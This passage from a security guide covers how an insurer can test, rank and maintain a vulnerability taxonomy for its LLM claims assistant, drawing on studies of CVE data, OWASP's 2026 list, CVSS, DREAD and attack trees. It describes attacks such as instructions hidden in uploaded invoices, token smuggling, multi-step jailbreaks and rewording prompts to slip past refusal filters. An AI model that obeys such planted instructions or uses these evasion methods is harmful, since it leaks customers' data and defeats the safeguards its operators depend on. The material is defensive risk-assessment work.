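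The test reveals a gap in W-15, which covers only text from a model or tool. Only 28 of the 133 neutralisation flaws carry the CWE number for unchecked model output. In many of the other 105, the harmful text probably came straight from a user, as it does in ordinary web applications, so W-15 excludes them. Up to a fifth of all the vulnerabilities could therefore end up in "other". The insurer can widen W-15 to cover text from any untrusted source instead of adding a new entry, because the repair is the same whoever wrote the text.

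W-09, by contrast, works well as a category. Wang and colleagues count 130 path traversal flaws, spread over five CWE numbers for different ways of writing a file path. A company that sorted by CWE number alone would have five groups for flaws that need essentially the same repair.

### Repairs that failed

Wang and colleagues could examine repairs for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities. They judged 24 of these repairs (8%) ineffective and traced 34 later vulnerabilities to them. Of the 58 vulnerabilities involved (24 original and 34 later), 27 were path traversal and 15 were injection. One failed repair for unchecked model output led to four new vulnerabilities.

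The true failure rate is probably higher than 8%. A failed repair looks successful until someone bypasses it and reports the bypass. When the researchers collected their data, people had had less time to do this for the newer repairs.

The insurer's record of a vulnerability therefore needs a link to any earlier vulnerability with the same cause. Without the link, a path traversal flaw that returns twice looks like three unrelated mistakes, when the cause may be one inadequate check. Testers should also try variations of the original attack after a repair, because several of the failed repairs blocked only the form described in the original report.

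### What the counts cannot say

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in each layer depends partly on where people look, so it doesn't show that the application layer is seven times as dangerous as the data layer. Huntr, which pays people to find flaws in particular projects, supplied 397 of the 597 reports that Wang and colleagues labelled. Some of these reports also appeared in other databases, but the researchers kept huntr's copy and removed the others. Four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) accounted for 178 of the 529 vulnerabilities, or a third. These projects may have been badly written, or popular with bounty hunters.

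Poisoned data almost never appears in such records, because it is rarely a flaw in a public product. *FLARE-AI* (2026) mentions only two CVE entries related to machine learning. This presumably refers to attacks on what a model has learned, since flaws in AI software number in the hundreds. AVID, a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, doesn't fill the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries there, all from 2022 and 2023.

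The result also depends on what researchers count. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used with LLMs. Five researchers read them and judged that 2,772 had nothing to do with LLMs. Of the remaining 116, only 41 required a model to do something during the attack, such as write a harmful database query. Wang and colleagues would count path traversal in a model server, but it would not be among these 41. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone who quotes a share of "LLM vulnerabilities" should say which rule produced it. The rule also affects severity, because 51.2% of the 41 were critical, a much larger share than among ordinary software flaws.

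Vulnerability counts can rise because people search harder. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The companies with the model more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. A supplier's CVE count could therefore rise because a competitor obtained a better tool and outside researchers switched to the supplier's code. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the companies and disclosure rules differ between countries, but worse programming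 can't easily explain such a sudden change.

Records of incidents have a different bias. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm caused by AI, relies heavily on the press and public submissions and therefore favours newsworthy events. It may miss technical flaws that companies quietly repair and attacks they never notice. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. If the insurer's assistant handles twice as many claims this year and the number of incidents also doubles, it is no more dangerous per claim than before.

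### A taxonomy tested on 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides threats into nine domains and 53 narrower types, drawn from 47 publications. To help companies estimate financial losses, it links each domain to kinds of loss such as legal penalties. Huwyler then classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database and found a category for every one. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain for seven. The paper doesn't itemise the other nine. Its description of the method dates the sample from 2019 to 2025, but its results give May to November 2025.

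Full coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, so it is a weaker result than it sounds. The misuse domain contained 61% of the cases. It includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI, which need very different fixes.

The test gives no evidence that other people would classify the vulnerabilities the same way either, because Huwyler did all the classifying alone. People seem likely to disagree about some of the types. A tampered model from an outside source could be a "tainted open-source model" under poisoning or a "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain. Extraction appears under both adversarial threats and threats to intellectual property. Huwyler acknowledges that the low counts for bias and for gradual loss of accuracy probably reflect what companies disclose.

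*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) examines the measures people took after AI incidents. When the researchers applied their categories to 6,893 records, 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%, belonged in subcategories that the original scheme didn't have. A test that can reveal such gaps is more useful to people building a taxonomy than one in which every case fits an existing category.

Incident tests also need a rule for what counts as one case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether a repeat of the same failure is a new incident as an unsolved question. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database covered a single person, while others summarised thousands of cases. The insurer avoids part of the problem by counting vulnerabilities and events separately. If ten customers upload the same kind of invoice before anyone repairs the tool connection,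 the insurer records ten events but no new vulnerabilities.

### Language models as classifiers

Automated labelling has become more relevant since April 2026, when the US National Vulnerability Database stopped adding severity scores and weakness types to most new CVE entries. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to exploit and software that the US government uses or considers critical. More CVE entries will therefore lack a CWE number for the insurer to copy into its records.

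Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 entries from 2024. Its weakness type matched the official record for 70.9% of them, compared with 67.2% for a much simpler program that relies on the words in the description. For the 3,023 entries with less common weaknesses, where a tester would most want help, the model matched the record for only 7.0%.

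Larger models may do better, and sometimes the official label is wrong. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label nearly 319,000 CVE descriptions for about $395. Where an official label existed, the model's label matched it exactly in 73.1% of cases. Agreement rose to 84.5% when a broader or narrower version of the same weakness counted as a match, so much of the disagreement was about the level of detail. Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 disagreements and judged the model's label clearly more accurate in 72 and the official label in three. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mosievskiy was not a specialist and could see both labels and the model's reasoning.

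Mosievskiy also trained a smaller classifier, which scored 87.4% on descriptions on which Claude and the official record agreed, but 75.6% on an outside test that included ambiguous ones. A company that tests its taxonomy only on clear cases will similarly overestimate how well it works.

The most relevant experiment for LLM pipelines is in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), two members of OWASP's project. They had three language models sort 6,639 reports into twenty candidate entries for OWASP's list. Precision, the share of reports assigned to a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which the models confused with data poisoning. It was 31% for exposure of hidden context, because attackers often expose the hidden text to write a better prompt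 injection, so one report fits both entries.

These confusions are largely a problem of definitions, and a newer model wouldn't necessarily solve it. People had trouble too. One of the researchers labelled 1,200 reports before seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the researcher overruled the consensus in 553 cases, or 46%. There was no second reviewer, so it's unclear whether the votes helped the researcher notice things they had missed or the researcher gave in to three confident votes.

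About 38% of those 1,200 reports fitted none of the twenty entries. The study's base classifier never used the "out of scope" label, so it put all of these reports in a category. If the insurer uses a model to classify findings, it should test the model on some that fit no category and check that it labels them "out of scope".

Testers can best use a model as an additional rater, looking at its answer only after recording their own. If its answer differs from both of theirs, someone can look at the case again. Reports of prompt injection usually quote the attacker's text, so the model should have no tools, and a person should confirm its answer.

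### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer can test its entries in a few days of work. All the figures below are invented.

1. **Choose the sample.** The security team picks 60 findings that it did not use to write the definitions. It has too few of its own, so it adds published cases, including some of the 41 from Ma and colleagues for the interface entries. For poisoning, which CVE records hardly cover, a colleague who didn't write the entries turns research papers into short case descriptions. Every entry gets at least two cases.
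2. **Remove the old labels.** The team deletes earlier categories, CWE numbers and the names of the people who repaired each flaw, since any of these could give away the answer.
3. **Classify blind.** Two testers who did not write the taxonomy work separately with only the written definitions. For each finding they choose one weakness, "other" or "not yet known", and give a reason in a sentence. "Other" means that they understand the flaw and no entry fits. "Not yet known" means that the record lacks information, which is a fault of the record and not of the taxonomy.
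4. **Measure.** The team calculates the plain agreement, kappa and the share of findings that either tester put in "other", and makes a table of disagreements.
5. **Revise.** A third person settles the disagreements and turns each decision into a written rule. If several findings in "other" need the same repair, the team widens an entry or adds one.
6. **Repeat on fresh findings.** The testers classify 60 new cases with the revised definitions.

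Before starting, the insurer decides to stop when kappa reaches 0.8 and no more than 5% of findings are in "other". These limits are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance makes it harder to declare success early.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 60 | 60 |
| Testers chose the same entry | 44 (73%) | 54 (90%) |
| Kappa, if chance agreement is 10% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
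| Findings in "other" | 9 (15%) | 3 (5%) |

In the first round, five of the nine findings in "other" are ordinary injection flaws, which confirms that W-15 is too narrow. Three concern tool calls that the pipeline never logged. None of the twenty entries has logging as its repair, so the team adds W-21, missing records of what the pipeline did. The team leaves the last finding, a memory error in a library, in "other" because such errors are rare and the insurer would repair this one by installing an update.

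With only 60 findings, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the test provides almost no evidence about an entry that appeared only twice. The insurer can add new findings each year and re-examine the rarer entries once it has more cases.

The organisation should also report the result of the last round of labelling, whatever it is. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) followed a careful plan, using 40% of the incidents to build the categories, 20% to validate them and 40% for a final test. Its kappas, from 0.89 to 0.93, are excellent. But the researchers write that they adopted the best result after several rounds of labelling, and the best of several results is partly due to luck.

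Two testers can also agree on the wrong entry. If both file a finding under W-15 but the developers' new output check doesn't stop the attack, the label was wrong, even if kappa is high. The team should correct the record and add the case to W-15's definition as an example of what it excludes.

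## Ranking the entries

The insurer's taxonomy now has 21 entries, and its developers can't fix everything at once, so they need an order of priority. The severity of each entry depends on the system where the weakness occurs. W-17, a tool with wider access than the current user, is serious in the claims assistant because the tool can open any customer's file. It would hardly matter in a tool that looks up garages' opening hours.

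Invicti reports that the severity scale in OWASP's entry on hidden context exposure runs from informational to critical. An assistant does no harm by revealing an instruction to be polite, but it may give an attacker a way into a server if it reveals a password.

The insurer can still rank its entries, as long as the ranking describes its own pipeline on a given date. It can score every open vulnerability and give each entry the score of its worst one. An average would be misleading. If W-12 contained one vulnerability that scored 9.8 and nine that scored 4.0, the average would be about 4.6, and finding further low-scoring flaws would reduce it. An entry with no open vulnerabilities gets no score, and the team should note whether anyone has looked for them.

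### Likelihood, impact and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that someone exploits a vulnerability within a stated period. Impact is the harm that would follow. Confidence is how well the evidence supports the other two estimates. The insurer should record all three separately because they call for different actions. A vulnerability with high impact and strong evidence needs repair, but one with high impact and weak evidence may first need investigation. Poisoned pretraining data (W-03) is of the second kind, since the evidence comes from experiments and simulations. If the team multiplied its impact by a low confidence score, W-03 would fall to the bottom of the list and nobody would look for better evidence.

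Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what attackers want and how often they try. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) replace likelihood with feasibility in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. An assessor inspects files such as build logs and server settings and scores each protective measure from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn these scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS. Impact gets a separate level. The method assumes that an attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying, so feasibility is not a probability, and an easy attack may still be rare because nobody would gain from it.

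Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source projects by raising the scores of a chosen set of measures to the maximum on paper. For KServe, a program for serving models, the summary score for feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184, and the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. The measures that would stop the worst remaining technique were outside the chosen set, so it was as feasible as before, and a manager who saw only the summary score would have missed this.

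The fixed rules make the result reproducible but not necessarily correct, because people still choose the score for each measure and decide which measures count against which attack.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP's earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* quotes the project's leaders, who didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier where votes and incidents differed sharply.

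Votes and incidents both supported a higher rank for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth mainly because of the votes. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, which may explain the voters' concern.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, an engineer who created another OWASP project, attributes the fall to other entries being more urgent. Ranks are relative, so the lower rank is not a reason for a company to stop checking its model's output.

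### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection kept first place, although a ranking based on incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says companies' defences keep the incident count low, which it calls a "defense effect". Its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, concludes that the count "understates the risk".

This explanation is plausible for the harm database, which records events, but weaker for vulnerability databases, which record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw has a CVE number although there was no evidence of an attack. Companies also defend against path traversal, yet it still accounts for many CVE entries, partly because people earn money by reporting it. A stronger effort against prompt injection could produce more entries, since more testers would be looking for it.

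Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, detection probably isn't keeping the count low. Companies may instead be limiting what a model can do after a successful injection, so that the attack causes no harm worth reporting. The low count would then be a fair measure of harm at those companies, but a poor guide to harm at companies with weaker limits.

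There are at least three other possible explanations. Victims may not notice an injection or may keep it quiet. People may file it under the damage it caused, such as a data leak. Or the voters may overestimate the danger, because striking demonstrations are easy to remember and some voters work for companies that sell protection. These are arguments, not findings, and more than one could be true. Different data would support each:

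| Explanation for the low count | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Good defences | For the same number of attempts, poorly protected companies suffer far more harm |
| Under-reporting | Prompt injection makes up a larger share of confidential records, such as those of firms that investigate break-ins |
| Misclassification | A random sample of incidents under other headings includes many that began with prompt injection |
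| Overestimation by voters | Even poorly protected companies see few attempts or little harm |

Misclassification would be the easiest to check, because OWASP already has the reports. Lambros and Wilson found high precision for prompt injection, but that doesn't rule out misclassification, because precision doesn't account for reports that should have been labelled prompt injection but weren't.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, a gap Invicti describes as the widest in the list. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP argues that wrong answers do more damage now that models' output triggers tool calls and other actions, and that voters haven't yet taken this into account.

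Another possibility is that the two groups of evidence measure different things. A security specialist may reasonably give a low vote to a failure that involves no attacker, while a database of harm includes it. Customers and journalists can also see false answers more easily than a hidden instruction in an invoice. The insurer keeps false answers without an attacker in its quality register, so it can't use OWASP's rank for misinformation to decide where to put a doctored policy document.

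OWASP treats a low count as evidence of good defences in one case and a high count as evidence of neglected danger in the other. Both readings could be right, but if neither a high nor a low count can lower an entry's priority, the counts don't provide a check on the votes. To use them as a check, OWASP would need to decide before the next edition what count would lead it to rank prompt injection lower.

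### How much the weights matter

An invented example shows how the weights can decide the order. It is not OWASP's exact formula. Suppose two entries have scores from 0 to 1:

| Entry | Votes | Incidents | Total at 75/25 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

At 75/25, A's total is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, well ahead of B's. At equal weights, B leads. To find where the order changes, let w be the weight of the incidents. The totals are equal when 0.90 − 0.80w = 0.40 + 0.55w, so w = 0.50 / 1.35 ≈ 0.37. B leads whenever incidents count for more than about 37%.

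The right weight depends on how far people trust each source, so it can't be calculated. Whoever publishes the ranking can at least state the weight at which neighbouring entries swap places. If A stayed ahead at any weight up to 90%, readers could ignore the choice of weights. Here a modest change reverses the order, so it would be more honest to call the two entries close.

### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to express the severity of a single software flaw, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its base score combines exploitability, which is how easily someone can carry out an attack, with the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, the exploitability formula is:

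Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Suppose a customer of the insurer types a request that makes the assistant fetch a stranger's claim. The attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no unusual conditions (0.77), requires an ordinary customer account (0.62) and needs no help from another person (0.85). Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84.

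CVSS assigns a high loss of confidentiality the value 0.56. Integrity and availability are unaffected, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The sum of impact and exploitability is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, 6.5.

Very different attacks can get the same score. If a garage hides the instruction in an invoice, the garage needs no account (0.85) but depends on a customer to upload the file (0.62). This swaps the two values, so the score is still 6.5. A request that shuts the assistant down for everyone also scores 6.5, because a high loss of availability has the same value as a high loss of confidentiality. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little to separate individual attacks on LLMs.

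CVSS also has only two levels of attack complexity, low and high, and neither fits a prompt that works one time in ten. Choosing "high" instead of "low" for the request above would change the attack complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44 and lower the score from 6.5 to 5.3.

A base score also doesn't estimate likelihood. The Langflow and Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws had the same score, but attackers apparently exploited only the first. CVSS is still useful for published flaws in frameworks, because they usually have a score already. The insurer should record the CVSS version, since version 4.0 no longer uses this formula.

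### OWASP's scoring system for AI

OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten entries to nine documents, including OWASP's own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A special system makes sense because CVSS has no separate field for how independently a model can act. But combining that information with what CVSS already records can cause new problems.

Before adopting any scoring system for AI, the insurer should use it to score one ordinary software flaw and check that the result isn't absurd. For example, an invented formula, not the one AIVSS uses, might average a CVSS score with a score from 0 to 10 for the model's independence. The insurer's tool connection might then get (6.5 + 8) / 2 = 7.25. A flaw that let any outsider take over the serving software could have a CVSS score of 9.8 but an independence score of only 1, because the serving software takes no actions of its own. Its average would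 be 5.4, well below the tool connection's, although a complete takeover is worse.

### DREAD and attack complexity

DREAD is an older method named for its five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, assessors rate each criterion from 0 to 10 and average the ratings. If the insurer rated the leak of a stranger's claim 8, 6, 7, 3 and 7, the score would be 31 / 5 = 6.2.

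*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) applied DREAD to fifty attacks on LLMs in education and rated four as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. The insurer can't adopt this ranking because a school and an insurer have different things to lose. The paper's literature review also excluded studies that dealt only with privacy, the insurer's main concern.

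DREAD's five criteria don't seem independent of one another, though Zahid and colleagues describe them that way. Reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability all concern how easy an attack is, so ease makes up three-fifths of the score, and an attack that works every time is usually also easy to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi object that DREAD lacks standardised scoring and that its ratings are rarely tied to published vulnerabilities, which makes results hard to compare. Rating discoverability can also lead a company to wrongly feel safe because nobody has found a flaw yet.

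Zahid and colleagues also group the fifty attacks by complexity. A low-complexity attack takes a single step, needs little expertise or requires no inside knowledge of the model. A medium-complexity attack takes several steps in sequence but no very specialised techniques, and a high-complexity attack requires advanced skills or deep knowledge of the system. Among attacks that use images, they rate adding malicious text to an image as low, exploiting the links between text, sound and pictures as medium, and making tiny changes to pixels as high.

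These definitions overlap. A jailbreak that takes five ordinary messages is medium because it has several steps, but low because it needs no inside knowledge. "Complexity" also means something different in CVSS, where it covers conditions such as timing or configuration, not the attacker's skill. An altered image that takes an expert to make but then works every time could be high under these definitions and low in CVSS.

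Complexity helps estimate who could carry out an attack, but it is a poor basis for sorting attacks into categories. Once somebody publishes a program that alters the pixels automatically, a beginner can carry out the attack, which would then have to move to another category even though the weakness hasn't changed. The insurer should record complexity, with the date it was assessed, in a separate field beside the attack label.

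### Scoring whole paths with attack trees

The methods above score one vulnerability at a time, but several of the insurer's worst cases pass through many components. Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack trees for such cases and apply them to a healthcare assistant. The root of each tree is an attacker's goal, such as obtaining patients' records. The steps towards that goal are below the root, divided into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, the attack itself.

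Each step gets a CVSS exploitability score, based on a similar published flaw where one exists. If any one of several steps is enough, the group gets the highest score among them, because an attacker will choose the easiest. If all the steps are necessary, the group gets the lowest score. Impact is scored only once, at the goal, because scoring it at each step would count the same harm several times.

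The tree shows where one repair would block many paths. In the healthcare case, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model and malicious prompts often met at a few shared points. Likewise, among the insurer's nine paths from inputs to outputs, every path to the claims records passes through the tool connection.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for attack complexity has a flaw, however. The execution step gets the same complexity as most of the preconditions, and a tie counts as high. They call this conservative, but high complexity lowers the score, so a tie makes the system look safer.

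Suppose the insurer draws a tree for the leak of a stranger's claim. Its only precondition is that a customer types the request, which is rated low complexity. The execution step keeps its exploitability of 2.84, and adding the impact of 3.60 gives 6.44, rounded up to 6.5. The team then adds a second way in, a hidden line that has to get past a filter, and rates its complexity high. With one precondition rated low and the other high, the tie makes the execution step's complexity high and lowers its exploitability to 1.62. The path score falls to 5.22, rounded up to 5.3, even though the attacker has gained an option. Using the complexity of the easiest precondition would keep the score at 6.5.

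Taking the lowest score also ignores the number of steps. A path with five difficult steps gets the same score as a path with one, although the attacker has more chances to fail. If each step independently succeeded half the time, the longer path would succeed about 3% of the time.

The method also gives no credit for logging, because records don't make an attack harder. W-21 (missing records of what the pipeline did) would therefore never rise in such a ranking, even though the insurer needs those records to find out that a file has gone to a stranger.

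### Three entries ranked by CVSS and DREAD

The insurer's team scores one invented vulnerability under each of three entries:

| Entry | Vulnerability | CVSS | Five DREAD ratings | DREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-17 | A customer obtains a stranger's claim | 6.5 | 8, 6, 7, 3, 7 | 6.2 |
| W-19 | One request keeps the agent busy until the service stops | 6.5 | 4, 10, 9, 9, 9 | 8.2 |
| W-01 | Someone with a stolen staff password plants a false policy wording | 4.8 | 8, 5, 3, 9, 3 | 5.6 |

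W-17 and W-19 have the same CVSS score because both attacks need the same access and each causes a high loss of one kind. W-01 scores lower because the attack works only if the search selects the planted text, the model relies on it and a customer asks the right question.

W-19 ranks clearly first under DREAD. Anyone with an account can find the attack and repeat it, so its high ratings for discoverability, exploitability and reproducibility outweigh its modest damage. If the team averaged only damage and affected users, W-01, which came last under both methods, would lead with 8.5, followed by W-19 with 6.5 and W-17 with 5.5.

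The DREAD scores for W-17 and W-01 also differ by only three points out of a possible 50, and two assessors could easily disagree by that much.

Neither method accounts for whether the insurer can undo the harm, how strong the evidence is or what the repair would cost. The insurer can restart a stopped service, but it can't take back a stranger's file once someone has read it. The insurer has its own evidence for W-17, the invoice with the hidden line, while the evidence for W-01 comes only from the laboratory.

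To rate the effort each repair takes, the team can borrow Nagaraja and Bahsi's four levels, which run from a small change by one engineer to a programme across the whole organisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi put tighter access permissions and a list of allowed tool calls at level 1 or 2. The insurer should therefore repair W-17 first and then W-19, where limits on steps and time are also likely to take little work. W-01 can come third if the hash check on policy documents takes longer to build, but there is no reason to delay it if the check would take only an afternoon.

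## Assigning owners and tests, and keeping the taxonomy current

The insurer has ranked W-17 first, but its assistant can still open any customer's claim. Someone has to fix the weakness, and someone else has to check that the fix works. The team therefore adds five fields to each entry and keeps them separate from the eight that define the weakness, because the new fields change much more often.

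| Field | Content for W-17, a tool with wider access than the current user |
|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the tool connection's developers |
| Control | The claims system takes the customer's identity from the login session and refuses requests for anyone else's claim |
| Test | Log in as one customer and request ten claims that belong to others |
| Test evidence | Date, software version, tester's name and the claims system's log of ten refusals |
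| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the tool connection gains a new function |

The tester should send the ten requests directly to the tool connection as well as through the web chat. In the chat, the model may decline to make a request, and then the claims system never receives it. The tester would record a pass even if the permission check didn't exist, so the evidence has to include the claims system's log as well as the assistant's answers.

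### Who owns an entry

W-17 is easy to assign because one team can repair it. But W-13, untrusted text in prompts, involves five components. The security team can't change any of the software, and if each team owns its own part, they can all finish their work while the invoice with the hidden line still gets through. The insurer should assign W-13 to the manager responsible for the whole claims assistant, who can set priorities for all the teams involved. The manager keeps the control and the test up to date, while each vulnerability filed under W-13 still goes to the team whose component needs the repair.

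For some entries, only a supplier can make the repair. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services and compared the 50 defences among them. Customers could deploy 20 on their own, but the other 30 needed the provider. Whoever manages the supplier's contract should own an entry that depends on that supplier. The control may then be a contract term or a limit on what the insurer sends to the supplier.

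An owner may also decide to leave a flaw unrepaired, perhaps because the component is due for replacement. The record then needs the reason and an expiry date for the decision.

### Where people use the taxonomy

Using the taxonomy takes the least work at design review, because there is no code to change yet. Suppose the developers want the assistant to book repair appointments. The reviewer looks up the entries for the tool connection and asks whether the new function can also cancel appointments, whose appointments it can see, and whether the customer has to confirm a booking.

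In purchasing, the buyer turns the entries that only a supplier can fix into questions. Zhou and colleagues' review cites two audits that show why buyers should ask about hosted models. In a 2024 audit of nine providers, 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced measurably different output from the versions Meta had published. In another audit from that year, 8 of 17 providers stored parts of earlier prompts to answer faster, and 7 of those 8 shared the store between users, so one customer can time the responses to guess what another has typed. The insurer should ask which exact model will answer its requests and whether the supplier keeps each customer's stored prompts separate.

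A red team, which attacks its own company's systems with permission, can start with the entries that nobody has tested or whose last test is oldest. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a red-teaming manual with eight phases, including planning, reconnaissance and mapping the attack surface. It also includes a separate guide to choosing a red-teaming vendor. If the insurer hires outsiders, the contract should require them to report the weakness, component, attack and harm separately, so that the insurer's staff don't have to work these out from a narrative.

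People who report bugs shouldn't have to choose a category. A claims handler can describe what the assistant did and attach the conversation. Someone on the security team then fills in the fields, using "not yet known" where necessary.

During an incident, the team should stop the harm before classifying anything, for example by switching off the assistant's e-mail. The inventory names the person who can do that. Afterwards, the team checks whether the vulnerability's entry had a control that had passed its test. If it did, the test was too weak, and the team has to fix both the test and the flaw.

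### A listed control may not work

A table of controls can look reassuring even if nobody has tested the controls by attacking them. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured which attacks several common defences stop. The experiment, run in May 2026, used four small programs that imitate an LLM service without containing a model. The first had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which looked for eight patterns of suspicious wording. The third had only budget limits, which capped the length of answers, permitted a single model and allowed five requests per second from one address. The fourth combined the filter and the limits, required a login to see its list of tools, and removed credentials and personal data from text.

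An automated scanner ran 17 prepared attacks, called probes, from five of OWASP's ten categories against each program. One probe could produce several findings because the scanner sent it to several addresses on the same server. Maiorano repeated the scan ten times on each program and got identical counts. The category names below are from OWASP's 2025 edition.

| Category | Probes | Findings with no defences | Filter only | Budget limits only | All defences |
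|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The filter removed every finding in two categories and none in the other three. A company that looked only at the total would see findings fall from 40 to 25 and might not realise that three categories had not improved.

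The column for budget limits is misleading. Findings fell from 12 to 0, even though these limits don't detect prompt injections. The scanner was sending more than five requests per second, so the server rejected many of them, including attacks that would otherwise have worked. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would get through. Maiorano points out that a limit like this can hide an information leak, and that a company that later raises the limit for heavy users would unknowingly bring the leak back.

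The result for excessive agency is also narrow, because the probes mainly checked whether an outsider could see the list of tools without logging in. The login requirement is therefore the likely reason the findings disappeared, though Maiorano didn't test it on its own. If the insurer passed these probes, it still wouldn't know whether its tool connection refuses to open a stranger's claim.

### What happened when the attacks were reworded

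Maiorano then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword a larger set of 60 attacks, each in five ways, while avoiding the original trigger words. This time Maiorano sent the requests slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The filter blocked 4 of 20 prompt injections in their original wording (20%) and 5 of 100 reworded ones (5%). For system prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 reworded versions.

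The filter that had removed every prompt injection finding in the scan therefore stopped only a fifth of a broader set of attacks, even before any rewording. The samples are small, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 reworded attacks by hand to confirm they still had the same aim. Even so, the insurer shouldn't treat a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks as a measure of protection.

Maiorano also concludes that rewording an attack does little to get it past budget limits. This is plausible, because the limits count tokens and requests regardless of wording. But in the slower test, the program with only budget limits blocked none of the attacks before or after rewording, so the test couldn't have shown a decline in blocking.

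In a further test, Maiorano put a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences, and the block rates were the same as for the filter alone. The test could have missed refusals in Gemini's own words, because it counted an attack as blocked only if the answer contained one fixed phrase or the server returned certain error codes. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's safety training did nothing, and Maiorano doesn't claim this in general.

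Demanding tests are also scarce in the research literature. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 defences meant to keep a model within its rules, and only five had gone through a full adaptive evaluation, in which the attackers know the defence and adjust to it. They cite a study in which researchers got past all twelve defences they tried. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

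The insurer can reflect these differences by marking each control as "listed", "tested with fixed attacks" or "tested by people who adapted their attacks". The test evidence should also show which control stopped each attack. Otherwise the insurer may credit its filter with stopping an attack that a rate limit stopped.

### Resource abuse

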